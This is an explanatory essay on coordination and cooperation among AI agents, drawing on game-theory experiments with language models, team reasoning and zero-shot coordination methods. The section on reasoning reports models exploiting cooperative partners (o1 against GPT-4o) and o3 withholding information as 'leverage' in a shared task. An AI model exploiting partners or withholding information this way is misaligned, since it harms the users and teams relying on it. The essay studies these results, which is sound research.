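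Kumar, Bharathwaj and Jurgens (2026) provide better evidence in *Cooperative Profiles Predict Multi-Agent LLM Team Performance in AI for Science Workflows*. They ran 41 models with downloadable weights through six games, including a weakest-link game like the one in which human groups slid to the lowest effort. Ten players each choose an effort from 0 to 10 and receive twice the group's lowest effort, minus their own effort. As in the human experiment, a player gains on average from raising their effort by one step only if there is a better than even chance that all the others do the same. People end up at an effort of about 3 or 4 in games like this, but 64% of the models' results were close to the best outcome.

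The same models did much worse when their interests conflicted. In a public goods game, where players contribute to a pool that benefits everyone, only 2.4% of results came near the best outcome. In a game about a shared resource, only 0.5% did. So these models did much better when success depended on mutual confidence than when each could gain by taking advantage of the others.

This matches what Ilami and Heydari found in games other than the Stag Hunt, which their ten identical agents solved. In the games with conflicting interests, results got worse when agents could see more of each other's past choices. In the public goods game, the group did best when agents saw none of those choices. Seeing others free-ride seems to have encouraged more free-riding. Ilami and Heydari tested only one small model, so this may not hold for stronger ones.

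### Does stronger reasoning help?

Reasoning models work through a problem in text before they answer, and two studies from 2025 suggest this makes them less cooperative. In *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models*, Li and Shirado (2025) ran each one-shot game 100 times with each model. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, OpenAI's GPT-4o cooperated 95 times, while OpenAI's reasoning model o1 cooperated 16 times. Making GPT-4o work through fifteen steps cut its cooperation in a public goods game from 96% to 33%. Over ten rounds, groups of four GPT-4o agents earned an average of 3,932 points, while groups of four o1 agents earned 740. In mixed groups, o1 earned more than its GPT-4o partners by exploiting them.

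Reasoning had much less effect on some other models. Claude 3.7 Sonnet cooperated 100 times in the Prisoner's Dilemma without extra reasoning and 96 times with it, and DeepSeek-V3 cooperated only 3 times even without extra reasoning.

*Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues, 2025) tested seven agents in a public goods game that lasted fifteen rounds. Each agent had 20 tokens per round and could pay to reward or punish others if it joined a group that allowed this. Each token put into the common pool grew to 1.6 tokens, but when all seven agents were in one group, the contributor got back only about 0.23 tokens. On average, the non-reasoning models contributed between 14 and 19 tokens, while the reasoning models o1-mini and o1-preview contributed 5 and 9.

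Their results for another reasoning model, o3-mini, are more mixed. Its contributions rose from 9 to 13 tokens as it reasoned for longer. Yet at the longest setting it earned 37 tokens a round, less than the 40 that agents would earn if they all contributed nothing and nobody punished anyone. This is probably because these agents punished each other a lot, and each punishment cost the punisher one token and the target three.

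Later results don't show a general decline in cooperation. Kumar and colleagues found that reasoning versions of models were on average no further from the best outcome than the ordinary versions. Asking a model to think step by step made no difference, but asking it to think about what the other players were thinking helped slightly. In Affonso's three comparisons of a model with and without reasoning, cooperation changed by less than six percentage points. In *Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 and GPT-5.2 behaved sensibly and very differently from o1, cooperating 91% of the time with generous partners and 18% of the time with extortionate ones.

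In a Prisoner's Dilemma played once, an agent that aims only to maximize its own points should defect, and better reasoning will make it do so more reliably. Its choice then depends on its goals. *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models* (Malenfant, 2026) tests this directly. An agent can keep a reward of 0.35 for itself, or give up that reward plus a small additional amount to find a safety fact that another agent needs. Finding the fact earns the team 1 point in total, of which the agent gets a fixed share. If the additional amount is 0.10, the agent gains by helping only if its share is above 45%, although the team gains whatever the agent's share.

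The models understood these payoffs almost perfectly but acted on them differently. GPT-5.6 Sol never helped when its share was just below the threshold and always helped when it was just above. When helping went against their own payoff, Claude Opus 4.8 still helped 46% of the time and Claude Fable 5 98% of the time. But Fable 5 was much less helpful in the full version of the game, where its partner was another agent instead of a script. It looked for the fact only 6% of the time in that version when the cost was 0.15.

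Some models withhold help even when they lose nothing by giving it. In *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (2026), OpenAI's o3 did badly at a shared task because it withheld information to bargain with. It mentioned "leverage", though nothing in the task called for that. GPT-4.1-mini almost never withheld information on purpose, but it also did badly because it lacked skill. A stronger model would probably fix GPT-4.1-mini's failure but not o3's.

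Whether reasoning helps therefore seems to depend on the cause of the failure. The newer models in Anthropic's experiments were better at merging code, pooling facts and recognising that a rival had different orders, all of which require skill or an accurate picture of the other agents. Even on these tasks, using a larger model may not have the same effect as having a model reason more. In a bargaining game in *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models* (2026), a larger model coordinated better than a smaller one, but more reasoning by the same model raised neither its own payoff nor the group's. Anthropic's researchers conclude that neither greater intelligence nor making each agent individually well behaved automatically produces coordination.

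### How far the simulations can be trusted

How much a model cooperates can vary widely with the setup. Meta's Llama 3.3 70B contributed 19 of its 20 tokens in the game run by Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues, but its cooperation rate in Affonso's ten cooperation games was 20%. *The Memory Curse* (2026) found that Llama cooperated in every round of a Prisoner's Dilemma, however much of the history it could see, while the cooperation of OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B fell from 99% with one remembered round to 25% with eighty. The three studies used different games, prompts and partners, so a single cooperation rate is a poor guide to how a model will behave in a new situation.

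These games may also appear in models' training data. Li and Shirado didn't tell their agents that the game would repeat, partly because that data may include the finding that cooperation is beneficial in repeated games. An agent that recognises a textbook problem may give the textbook answer but behave differently when the same incentives arise in a booking system.

The more realistic experiments avoid this problem but have others. Paliskara and colleagues designed their scenarios so that requests would collide, so the results are useful for studying failures but little help in estimating how often they happen in ordinary use. The users are scripted and can't complain or switch to another assistant. The teams they compare consist of copies of one model, whereas real users will bring agents from different companies. Anthropic's researchers expect such agents to behave less alike than theirs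 did, which might prevent some collisions but could also make it harder for the agents to predict each other's actions.

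## Does it help to ask "what should we do?" instead of "what should I do?"

In Hi-Lo, an agent that asks what it should do can conclude only that it should choose Hi if the other agent will. Some philosophers and economists propose that the agents ask what they should do together. In this approach, called team reasoning, each agent works out which combination of choices is best for the group and then does its own part. The economists Michael Bacharach and Robert Sugden developed the most detailed versions. Bacharach applied the idea to games like Hi-Lo in *Beyond Individual Choice* (2006), which includes the chapter "The Hi-Lo Paradox". He died before finishing the book, and the philosopher Natalie Gold completed it with Sugden.

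### The argument step by step

Gold and Sugden (2007), in *Theories of Team Agency*, write team reasoning out as an argument with explicit premises. For Hi-Lo it goes roughly like this:

1. I am one of the two players.
2. Each of us thinks of the pair as a single agent, and this is common knowledge.
3. Each of us wants the pair's payoff to be as high as possible, and this is common knowledge.
4. Both choosing Hi gives the pair more than any other combination, and this is common knowledge.
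5. So I should choose Hi.

The conclusion is unconditional. The premises cover how the players see their situation and what they want, but not what the other player will choose, so the reasoning doesn't become circular. The same argument leads to stag in the Stag Hunt and, if the pair's payoff is the sum of the two players' payoffs, to cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma.

Gold and Sugden defend the argument by pointing out that individual reasoning has the same form. If the group has only one member, the premises reduce to "I want the best result for myself, and this option gives it to me". Someone who accepts the argument for one person needs a reason to reject it for two. The individual and group versions can lead to conflicting choices in the Prisoner's Dilemma, but they start from different assumptions about who is acting, so nobody can consistently use both at once.

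### Why caring about the other player isn't enough

Team reasoning differs from wanting the other player to do well. Colman, Pulford and Rose (2008), in *Collective rationality in interactive decisions*, show this with a player in Hi-Lo who gives 60% weight to her own payoff and 40% to her partner's. If both choose Hi, the outcome is worth 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 2 = 2 to her, the same as before. Because the two players' payoffs are equal in every outcome, no way of dividing the weight between them changes the game.

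Gold and Sugden make the same point with a Prisoner's Dilemma. Each player gets 8 if both cooperate and 6 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 10 and the other player gets 0. Suppose each player cares only about the average of the two payoffs.

| Average payoff | Cooperate | Defect |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 8 | 5 |
| Defect | 5 | 6 |

Neither player now gains by defecting on a cooperator, but mutual defection is still an equilibrium, and the players are in much the same position as Regan's two altruists. A pair that thinks of itself as one agent can choose a combination of actions (a cell in the table) rather than just one player's action (a row or a column).

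Not every equilibrium counts as teamwork. Gold and Sugden (2007), in *Collective Intentions and Team Agency*, describe two people who want the same resource. They get 2 each if they share it and −5 each if they fight. If one gives way, the other takes it all and gets 3, leaving the first with 0. Suppose that, by custom, the same person always gives way. Each is right about what the other will do, and neither gains by changing alone, but they are hardly acting together. If they reasoned as a team and valued the total, they would share and get 4 between them instead of 3.

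### When some people won't cooperate

The argument above assumes that everyone in the group thinks as a team member. Regan's remedy, co-operative utilitarianism, is an early version of team reasoning that doesn't make this assumption. In his theory, those willing to cooperate do their part in the plan that has the best results given how everyone else will behave.

If Whiff and Poof are both willing, they both push their buttons. If Poof isn't willing and won't push, Whiff is a team of one and shouldn't push either. In the weakest-link game, if everyone knows that one of the 16 players will stay at effort 4, the other 15 should also choose 4. They then get $1.00 each, compared with $0.70 if they stuck to the ideal plan of 7.

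Regan's co-operators aim at the good of everyone, so the group carrying out the plan can be smaller than the group it is meant to benefit. However, his principle requires them to know who is cooperating.

### When each player is unsure of the other

Bacharach (1999) replaced this knowledge with a probability. In his theory, whether people think as "we" depends on how they see the situation, much as one can see the same drawing as a duck or a rabbit, and they don't decide it. He expected most people to think as "we" in Hi-Lo, but to do so less reliably in the Prisoner's Dilemma, because a player may notice that her partner could double-cross her.

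Suppose each player in the Stag Hunt independently thinks as a team member with probability w, and otherwise plays safe and hunts hare. The team members need a plan that is best for the pair on average. If the plan is for both to hunt stag, there are three possible results.

| Who follows the stag plan | Probability | Total payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Both players | w² | 8 |
| Only one player | 2w(1 − w) | 3 |
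| Neither player | (1 − w)² | 4 |

The expected total is 8w² + 6w(1 − w) + 4(1 − w)², which simplifies to 4 − 2w + 6w². If the plan is for both to hunt hare, the total is always 4. The stag plan is therefore better when 6w² is greater than 2w, which means when w is above 1/3. (Telling only one of them to hunt stag gives 4 − w, which is never better than playing safe.)

An individual reasoner hunts stag only if she thinks the probability that her partner will do so is above 2/3. This threshold is twice the team reasoner's, but the two aren't directly comparable because they are probabilities of different things. The individual reasoner estimates how likely her partner is to choose stag, then compares her own expected payoffs. The team reasoner estimates how likely each player is to think as a team member, then compares what the pair would get under two plans. The individual's estimate leads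 back into the circle of mutual expectations, because her partner's choice depends partly on what the partner expects from her. In Bacharach's theory, at least, how people tend to see a situation doesn't depend on such expectations.

If w is 1/2, the stag plan has an expected total of 4.5, so a team reasoner hunts stag. She can then expect only 2 for herself, whereas hunting hare would have brought her 2.5.

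The threshold isn't always lower for a team. In the earlier example of ten hunters who all have to choose stag, the stag plan beats the safe plan only if w is above about 94.5%, and an individual reasoner needs the same confidence in each companion to choose stag. In the two-player game, a lone stag hunter still raises the hare hunter's payoff from 2 to 3, but in the ten-player game she helps nobody unless all the others choose stag too. Team reasoning therefore does little to make up for doubt in a large group.

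### Do people reason this way?

Nearly everyone chooses Hi in Hi-Lo, but this is weak evidence because other theories predict it too. The main rival, cognitive hierarchy theory, assumes that some people choose at random or pick whatever appeals to them, others choose the best reply to those people, others choose the best reply to that, and so on. Since the best reply to a random partner is Hi in Hi-Lo but hare in the Stag Hunt, everyone further up the hierarchy makes those choices too.

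Colman and colleagues looked for team reasoning in games with a single equilibrium and another outcome that was better for both players. They tested 81 people, mostly students, and paid them for one game chosen at random. In the first experiment, each player chose how to assign money to themselves and their partner. When the story was about raising funds for charity, 59% chose the option with the highest total and 35% chose the option that gave them the most. When it was about a game of poker, 22% chose the highest total and 59% chose the most for themselves.

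This shows that people's values depend a lot on the setting. But each player's choice added fixed amounts to the two payoffs, so players who wanted a high total didn't need to coordinate.

The second experiment used five abstract games with three options each. The last column of the table, calculated from the payoffs, shows which option would have given a selfish player the highest average payoff against a partner choosing at random.

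| Game | Team option | Equilibrium option | Third option | Best against a random partner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 53% | 15% | 32% | Third |
| 2 | 57% | 40% | 4% | Equilibrium |
| 3 | 56% | 5% | 40% | Team and third tie |
| 4 | 86% | 7% | 6% | Team |
| 5 | 54% | 46% | 0% | Equilibrium |

A majority chose the team option in every game. The 86% who chose it in game 4 may not all have been reasoning as a team, because a selfish player who expected their partner to choose at random would have picked the same option. In games 1, 2 and 5, where the two kinds of reasoning lead to different choices, 53% to 57% chose the team option. Most of the others chose the best reply to a random partner, so there seem to be two kinds of player.

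Between 76% and 88% of those who chose the team option expected their partner to choose it too. If they were right, they could have earned £1 more by choosing a different option, so Colman and colleagues reasonably conclude that these players weren't maximizing their own payoffs. But someone who cared about the pair's total payoff and expected her partner to choose the team option would also have chosen it, so the experiment doesn't show that the players thought of the pair as an agent.

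Bardsley, Mehta and colleagues (2010), in *Explaining Focal Points*, tested team reasoning against cognitive hierarchy theory more directly, with experiments in Amsterdam and Nottingham. Some participants picked an option from a list, some guessed what another person had picked, and some tried to match a partner. If the list has three beautiful cities and one dull one, cognitive hierarchy theory predicts that people trying to match will start from what others would pick, so they will choose a beautiful city and often fail to match. Team reasoners look for a rule that works if both follow it, such as "choose the odd one out", so both choose the dull city.

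The Amsterdam results strongly supported team reasoning, while the Nottingham results supported cognitive hierarchy. Questionnaire answers suggested that how people reason depends on the context. *Focal Points Revisited* (2017), a later experiment, compared team reasoning with choosing the best reply to a random partner, and Gold and Colman count it as evidence that people reason as teams. Some people seem to reason this way some of the time, which is roughly what Bacharach's w describes, but the experiments don't establish a value of w that would hold across games.

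### When to think as "we", and for what goal

The game theorist Ken Binmore called the case for cooperating in a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma "a wrong analysis of the wrong game". In his view, payoffs already include everything a player cares about, so a rational player must defect. Gold and Sugden reply that the payoffs represent what each player wants as an individual, and that the pair may want something else. Their reply works only if a pair can be an agent, which their argument assumes.

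The argument also doesn't settle when people should think as "we". Bacharach treats this as a matter of psychology. By Sugden's definition, to see yourself as a team member is to reason as a team while holding certain beliefs about whether others do (*What Is Team Reasoning?*, Philosophical Issues in Behavioural Science). He thinks people may choose to reason this way but aren't irrational if they don't.

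The philosopher Susan Hurley argued that a person has reason to think as "we" when she sees that her group could bring about results she prefers to any she could achieve alone. Gold and Colman object that this judges the group by the individual's goals without explaining why those goals should take priority. Similarly, economists sometimes model one person as a series of momentary selves with different preferences, and few people think the present self's preferences should always take priority. Gold and Colman conclude that the case for thinking as "we" probably has to rest on morality.

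This gap seems less serious for designing AI agents than for explaining human behaviour. A developer can instruct an agent to treat certain partners as its team, but must still choose the partners and the team's goal.

The team's choice of goal matters because almost any outcome on the Pareto frontier is best under some goal. In the standard Prisoner's Dilemma, if the goal gives the row player's payoff more than 60% of the weight, the team does best when the row player defects and the column player cooperates. Gold and Sugden avoid this by assuming that the goal treats the players symmetrically.

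The argument for asking "what should we do?" requires a single best combination of actions, but symmetry creates ties, as in the Battle of the Sexes. Istrate (2020) proves in *Game-Theoretic Models of Moral and Other-Regarding Agents* that breaking ties at random can divide the players' expected payoff by k^(n−1), where k is the number of tied options and n is the number of players. With three tied options and four players, that is a factor of 27.

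In his later work, Sugden requires instead that each player get more than she could guarantee herself alone. This rules out exploiting a cooperator, who gets 0 but could have guaranteed herself 1 by defecting. But he also accepts established customs that meet this condition even if they aren't optimal. So both players choosing Lo counts as a solution to Hi-Lo, because each gets 1. The most a player can guarantee herself is 2/3, by choosing Lo at random two times out of three. This version of team reasoning therefore no longer explains why players should choose Hi, which is the problem that made team reasoning attractive.

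### Team reasoners who meet a defector

Team reasoners can also be exploited. In the standard Prisoner's Dilemma, the total is 5 when one player cooperates and 2 when neither does. Gold and Colman point out that a team reasoner who values the total will therefore cooperate even if w is zero, and will expect to get nothing. With the payoffs of 10, 8, 6 and 0, she is more cautious and cooperates only if w is above 1/2. Bacharach didn't regard being exploitable as a flaw, because a team reasoner cares about the team's payoff.

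In Sugden's version, players do their part only if they have reason to believe that the others accept the same goal and reason in the same way. Gold and Sugden compare this to a treaty that each country commits to by ratifying, but that takes effect only once enough countries have ratified. Players can get this reassurance from public promises or from experience of how people usually behave.

Sugden's version protects its followers better but may leave strangers with no reason to act. Bacharach's gives strangers a reason to cooperate, but one of them may end up worse off as a result. The difference hardly matters in Hi-Lo, because neither player can gain at the other's expense. When AI agents represent users whose interests conflict, something like Sugden's condition seems necessary for the agents to keep sharing the principle.

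### Has anyone tested this in AI agents?

No published study seems to have tested team reasoning directly in LLM agents. The closest is *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models*, which gave the Amsterdam and Nottingham questions to more than 20 models, asking each question 90 times. The seven models in its main analysis did about as well as people on the Amsterdam questions but clearly worse on the Nottingham ones. The study measured how often answers matched, which doesn't show what kind of reasoning produced them. GPT-OSS-120B's long written arguments often ended with it choosing the first option on the list, which was a poor rule for a team because the order of the options was random. Cognitive hierarchy has had more attention, including a benchmark for language models called *CHBench* (2025).

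Cooperative results alone can't show whether asking "what should we do?" helps. *Cooperation Without Adaptation* (2026) distinguishes agents that respond to incentives from agents that contribute about the same amount however large the risk to the group. The models that chose high effort in Kumar and colleagues' weakest-link experiments may have been reasoning as a team or just following a cooperative habit. Paliskara and colleagues gave their agents a charter asking them to treat four code changes as one release, but it also included instructions for ranking the changes, so its effect can't be credited to thinking as a team.

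A better test would change the game while keeping the agent's information about each partner the same. Suppose an agent learns that each partner has an even chance of following the stag plan and otherwise hunts hare. A team reasoner should hunt stag with one partner but hare with nine. An agent with a cooperative habit would hunt stag in both cases, and a selfish agent would hunt hare in both. An agent that cared only about the total payoff would make the same choices as the team reasoner, so telling those two apart would still require a game like Hi-Lo in which the agent is told nothing about its partner.

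## Which coordination problems can be solved by reasoning alone?

Team reasoning needs a single best combination of choices, but many games have several that are equally good. *Rational coordination with no communication or conventions* (Goranko, Kuusisto and Rönnholm, 2017) examines to what extent players can coordinate in such games by reasoning alone. The paper covers win-lose coordination games, in which the players either all win or all lose. The players know the game and know that everyone wants to win, but they can't communicate and have no shared conventions.

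### What counts as a principle

A protocol specifies, for every game and each player's position in it, one or more options that the player may pick. A principle is a class of protocols, such as all those that never allow an option that is sure to lose. A principle solves a game if the players are certain to win whenever each follows some protocol in the class, even if they follow different ones.

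Players from different galaxies have no common names for things, so Goranko and colleagues concentrate on structural principles, which ignore the names of the options and of the players. "Avoid options that are sure to lose" is structural, but "choose the option that comes first in the alphabet" isn't. A structural principle can still be silly, like their example of choosing options that win against a prime number of combinations of the other players' choices.

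Their main example of good reasoning comes from a children's book by Thorbjørn Egner. Three robbers want to steal a cake from a bakery. They can break in at the front door with a crowbar or go through a dark basement with a lantern, and either way they need a ladder to reach the cake. Casper has the crowbar, Jesper the ladder and Jonathan the lantern. A policeman scatters them before they settle on a plan, and each must decide alone where to go.

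If Jesper takes the ladder to the front door, Casper needs to be there with the crowbar. If Jesper goes to the basement, it doesn't matter where Casper is. The front door is therefore never worse for Casper and sometimes better. In the same way, the basement is never worse for Jonathan. If Casper and Jonathan both choose this way, they get the cake whichever entrance Jesper goes to, because the right tool will be there.

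### From avoiding sure losses to using symmetry

The simplest principles assume nothing about the other players. A player avoids any option that is sure to lose and takes any option that is sure to win. This is enough if two friends want to meet in a café and one of the two cafés in town is closed.

Players can solve more games if they believe the others also follow these principles. Suppose two players each choose A, B or C. C always loses, B wins only against A, and A wins against both A and B. A doesn't guarantee a win, because the partner might choose C. But a player who trusts the partner to avoid C can be certain of winning with A.

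That doesn't help the robbers, because none of them has an option that is sure to win or sure to lose. They need the stronger principle of choosing an option that is at least as good as any alternative, whatever the other players do.

Sometimes no player has such an option, but players can still rule some out. Suppose a customer can arrive at a depot at one, two or three o'clock and wait until just after the next hour, while a courier can only stop by briefly on the hour.

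| | Customer arrives at 1 | Customer arrives at 2 | Customer arrives at 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Courier comes at 1 | meet | miss | miss |
| Courier comes at 2 | meet | meet | miss |
| Courier comes at 3 | miss | meet | meet |

The courier should not come at one, since coming at two works whenever coming at one would, and in another case too. For the same reason, the customer should not arrive at three. If each assumes that the other has worked this out, two o'clock is sure to work for both. This is collective reasoning, in which players rule out inferior options, assume that everyone has done so, and then reconsider the remaining options. Goranko and colleagues show that a game of this form with n options takes n − 1 rounds of elimination, so versions with more options require more confidence in the other player's reasoning.

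Other games require an argument from symmetry. Suppose one player chooses among three buildings and the other chooses among their five doors, and they meet if the chosen door belongs to the chosen building. One building has a single door and the other two have two doors each. No option is always better than another, so the players can't eliminate any. But they can't tell the two-door buildings apart, so any reason to pick one is equally a reason to pick the other. They can be sure of meeting only if one picks the single-door building and the other picks its door.

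Players can also use the symmetry between them to coordinate. For example, two friends can each go to a café, stay at home, or visit the other by bus or by train. They meet if both go to the café, or if one stays at home and the other visits. Any reason one has for staying at home or visiting applies to the other as well. If both stay at home or both visit, they miss each other, so both should go to the café. Symmetry arguments and repeated elimination each solve some games that the other can't.

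### Why reasoning can't choose between mirror images

Two drivers who meet on a narrow road pass safely if both swerve to their own right or both to their own left, and crash otherwise. No structural principle can guarantee that they pass safely.

To see why, suppose that a structural principle allows the first driver to swerve right. Swapping the words "left" and "right" throughout the description of the game doesn't change the game, because each driver still has two options and matching options still win. A principle that ignores names must therefore also allow the first driver to swerve left. The same is true of the second driver, so the principle allows one to go left while the other goes right, in which case they crash. To rule this out, they need a convention, such as a rule of the road. Otherwise they must rely on luck.

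If players can try again, choosing at random usually solves the problem quickly. Two people who block each other on a pavement can each decide at random whether to step aside, and on average they will get past on the second try. But no number of tries guarantees success, because each failure leaves them in mirror-image positions again.

Coordinating on one of three options is easier than on one of two. If two players pick different options out of three, both can see that exactly one is left and choose it in the next round, as Goranko, Kuusisto and Rönnholm (2020) explain in *Gradual Guaranteed Coordination in Repeated Win-Lose Coordination Games*. The players are sure to match by the second round, and Kuusisto and Rönnholm (2021) calculate in *The Optimal Way to Play the Most Difficult Repeated Coordination Games* that matching takes 1⅔ rounds on average. A similar method works for any odd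 number of options, but no structural protocol can guarantee a match when the number is even.

### Nine good levers and one slightly worse

In self-play, the usual way to train AI agents together, an agent learns by playing with copies of itself. The copies can settle on any convention that works for them, so agents from separate training runs may learn different conventions and fail to coordinate. Zero-shot coordination means doing well with an agent from another run without having practised together. In *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020) ask which learning rule independent designers should agree on if they don't know what games their agents will face.

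In the lever game, two strangers each pull one of ten levers and get paid only if they pull the same one. Nine levers pay 1 and the tenth pays 0.9. Agents trained by playing with copies of themselves learn to pull one of the nine, and they earn 1 when paired with those copies. But strangers who each pull one of the nine match only one time in nine, so they earn 0.11 on average. They would earn 0.9 by both pulling the tenth lever, which is the only one they can both single out because its payoff is different.

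Other-Play, the method Hu and colleagues propose, finds this answer by changing the training. The designer lists the game's symmetries, the relabellings that leave it unchanged. In each training game, the agent's partner uses the same strategy under a random relabelling. If J(π₁, π₂) is the average score when the players use strategies π₁ and π₂, self-play maximizes J(π₁, π₂), while Other-Play maximizes the average of J(π₁, φ(π₂)) over all relabellings φ. An agent that always pulls the third lever now matches its partner only one time in nine. No relabelling moves the 0.9 lever, so the agent learns to pull that one.

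The principle "choose the best outcome" fails here because there are nine best outcomes and it doesn't pick one. A better principle is to choose the best rule that both players could follow without a shared way of telling equal options apart. The two principles agree in Hi-Lo, which has only one best outcome, but they can lead to choices with very different payoffs. The odd lever would still be the right choice if it paid only 0.12, since any payoff above 1/9 beats guessing among the other nine. Team reasoners can also find the odd lever if they compare rules for the pair and not just outcomes.

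Hu and colleagues also tried Other-Play in Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see each other's cards but not their own, and can score up to 25. Self-play agents scored 24 with the partners they had trained with and 2.5 with agents from other runs. Other-Play, which treated the card colours as interchangeable, raised the score with agents from other runs to 15.3 and left the score with training partners almost unchanged. When 20 members of a board game club played with both kinds of agent, they averaged 15.8 points with the best Other-Play agent and 9.2 with a self-play agent. This is encouraging, though the sample is small.

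### Where reasoning ends and convention begins

Other-Play can itself leave ties between equally good plans. Treutlein, Dennis and colleagues (2021), in *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination*, give the example of a game with two levers and two rounds. Players gain 1 for a match, lose 1 for a mismatch, and see each other's first choice before the second round. If they match in the first round, they can match again by both repeating their choice or both switching levers. Other-Play may learn either plan, but an agent that learned to repeat will fail to match one that learned to switch.

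Treutlein and colleagues prove that adding a tie-breaking rule makes Other-Play the best possible method for designers who can agree on an algorithm but not on labels, but the rule can be arbitrary. In their experiments, agents chose the plan that a neural network with random weights scored highest. Agreeing on such a network beforehand is the kind of convention that researchers wanted to avoid. Treutlein and colleagues suggest that designers share only high-level ideas, not details such as code, but admit that this distinction is vague.

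Goranko and colleagues have the same trouble separating pure rationality from convention. Suppose two players each choose A, B or C, and they win if both choose A or if neither does. One could argue for B or C because each wins against two of the partner's options, while A wins against only one. One could also argue for A because B and C are interchangeable, which makes A the only unique option. Either argument works if both players follow it, but players who follow different ones always lose. So the two arguments can't both be requirements of reason, and Goranko and colleagues suspect that neither is.

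They also construct a single structural protocol that guarantees a win in every game except those where symmetry makes that impossible. It encodes the game as binary strings and uses the smallest one to pick a winning combination. Although the protocol doesn't depend on names, nobody would expect a stranger to use it.

Kuusisto and Rönnholm suggest that if exactly one protocol is optimal, rational players should arguably adopt it. In repeated matching games, exactly one protocol is fastest on average, except with four options, where infinitely many tie for fastest. But players may not agree on what to optimize. With seven options, the fastest protocol takes about 2.7 rounds on average and never guarantees a match. Always choosing an unused option takes 3 rounds on average but guarantees a match within four.

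Some writers doubt that reasoning alone can produce coordination. Margaret Gilbert (1990), in *Rationality, coordination, and convention*, argues that rational agents won't necessarily reach an outcome even if they all like it best. *Can we Rationally Learn to Coordinate?* (1996) argues that supposed proofs that individuals can learn to coordinate by reason alone rely on assumptions that already contain a convention.

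### How well trained agents now do with strangers

Other-Play needs a list of the game's symmetries, which can be hard to write for a complicated game. *High entropy leads to symmetry-equivariant policies in Dec-POMDPs* (Forkel, Ruhdorfer and colleagues, 2025) found that ordinary training can produce strategies that respect the symmetries if it strongly encourages agents to act at random while they learn, though this doesn't work in every game. Other researchers train agents with a wide variety of partners, but these agents often still do badly with partners they haven't met, according to *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking* (Kang, Lee and colleagues, 2026).

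With language models, developers can write the principle down. *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (Hayler, Chirra and colleagues, 2026) tested this in a signalling game. Alice sees a cat or a dog, and Bob has to guess which it is. The pair gets 10 points if he is right and loses 10 if he is wrong. Alice can signal with a light, on or off, without losing points, or she can give up 5 points to show Bob the animal. A shared code would earn the full 10, but "on means cat" and "on means dog" work equally well, so strangers who rely on the light would average 0, while showing the animal guarantees a net 5.

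In one game, Gemini 3 Pro used "on" to mean cat, and GPT-5.2 read it as dog because that seemed the natural convention. Hayler and colleagues then told the agents to avoid any signalling convention that an equivalent one could replace, which is close to a structural principle in plain English. The agents then consistently showed the animal. The instruction reduced failures in six of nine games for Grok 4.1 Fast and in five for GPT-5.2. But it also made agents too cautious in games where they could have developed a convention as they played, and it helped less when agents wrote a program to play for them.

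Newer models write much better programs. In *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators*, Chirra, Nakahashi and colleagues (2026) asked models to write programs that would work well with independently written ones. Each model had up to two hours to revise its program but couldn't test it with those partners. The programs played games including Overcooked V2, in which two cooks share a kitchen. The table gives average scores for a kitchen where the cooks have to form a convention during play.

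| Method | With its own partner | With a partner from a separate run |
|---|---|---|
| Self-play | 145 | −81 |
| Other-Play | 121 | −3 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 161 | 155 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 174 | 172 |

Programs written by different companies' models also worked well together. In Hanabi, the programs scored at most about 21 with partners from separate runs, while the best trained networks scored over 24. But the programs followed written conventions well. Chirra and colleagues paired them with a bot that plays by conventions human players use. Fable 5.1's programs scored 14.9 with this bot when the model hadn't been given the conventions and 20.3 when it had. Earlier methods scored below 6.

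Training has given these models much of the same knowledge, so their programs may match because the models favor the same conventions. If so, the same reasoning might fail with a partner that lacks this shared background. Memorized solutions probably don't explain the results. GPT-6 Astra couldn't name any of the six kitchen layouts, yet its programs beat every earlier method, and the models also did well in two newly designed kitchens. But shared training can still lead two models to try the same convention first in a kitchen that is new to both.

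## Does being alike help AI agents coordinate?

Thinking alike makes it easier for agents to make the same choice and harder for them to make different ones. Two drivers who meet on a narrow road can't tell from the situation alone whether to swerve left or right, but they pass safely if both think of swerving right first. But two agents that need to send their jobs to different servers both lose if each thinks of server A first.

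### Focal points and conventions

The economist Thomas Schelling argued in 1960 that people often coordinate by choosing an option that stands out, even if it pays no more than the others. He called such an option a focal point. For example, when two strangers can win a prize by naming the same side of a coin, most people say heads. *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models* reports that people who have to name the same number between 1 and 100 often choose 1, 50 or 100.

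In an influential 1969 account, the philosopher David Lewis described a convention as, roughly, a regular way of handling a recurring coordination problem. People follow it because they expect everyone else to, and another way would have worked just as well if people had expected that instead. Driving on the right is an example. A focal point can lead people who have never met to make matching choices. If they meet again, their earlier match gives them a reason to repeat the choice, so a focal point can become a convention.

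Matching another agent's choice depends on shared background. *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture* reports an experiment in which people in the US tried to name the same month as a stranger. 36% chose November, probably because they took part on 24 November. Language models given the same task chose January about half the time, and November wasn't among their five most common answers. When asked to name a car maker, 47% of the people said Ford and 23% said Toyota, while 98% of the models' answers were Toyota. People were trying to match people and models were trying to match models, so neither group chose badly. But a person and a model from this experiment would have named the same car maker only about 23% of the time.

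### Finding each other and staying apart

In the full experiment, 301 people and 16 models named items in 12 categories, including cities, colours and diseases. Some people only had to give a valid answer, some earned a bonus for matching a stranger's answer, and some earned it for giving a different answer from a stranger's. Each model answered every question 50 times under each of the three sets of instructions.

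| How often two answers matched | Any valid answer | Matching pays | Differing pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 14% | 31% | 4% |
| Copies of one model | 58% | 72% | 27% |
| Different models | 36% | 52% | 8% |

Copies of a model matched more than half of the time without trying, so being alike accounted for much of their success at matching. But they also changed their answers to suit the task. About 6% of the models' answers were 1 when any positive number would do, compared with 79% when they had to match.

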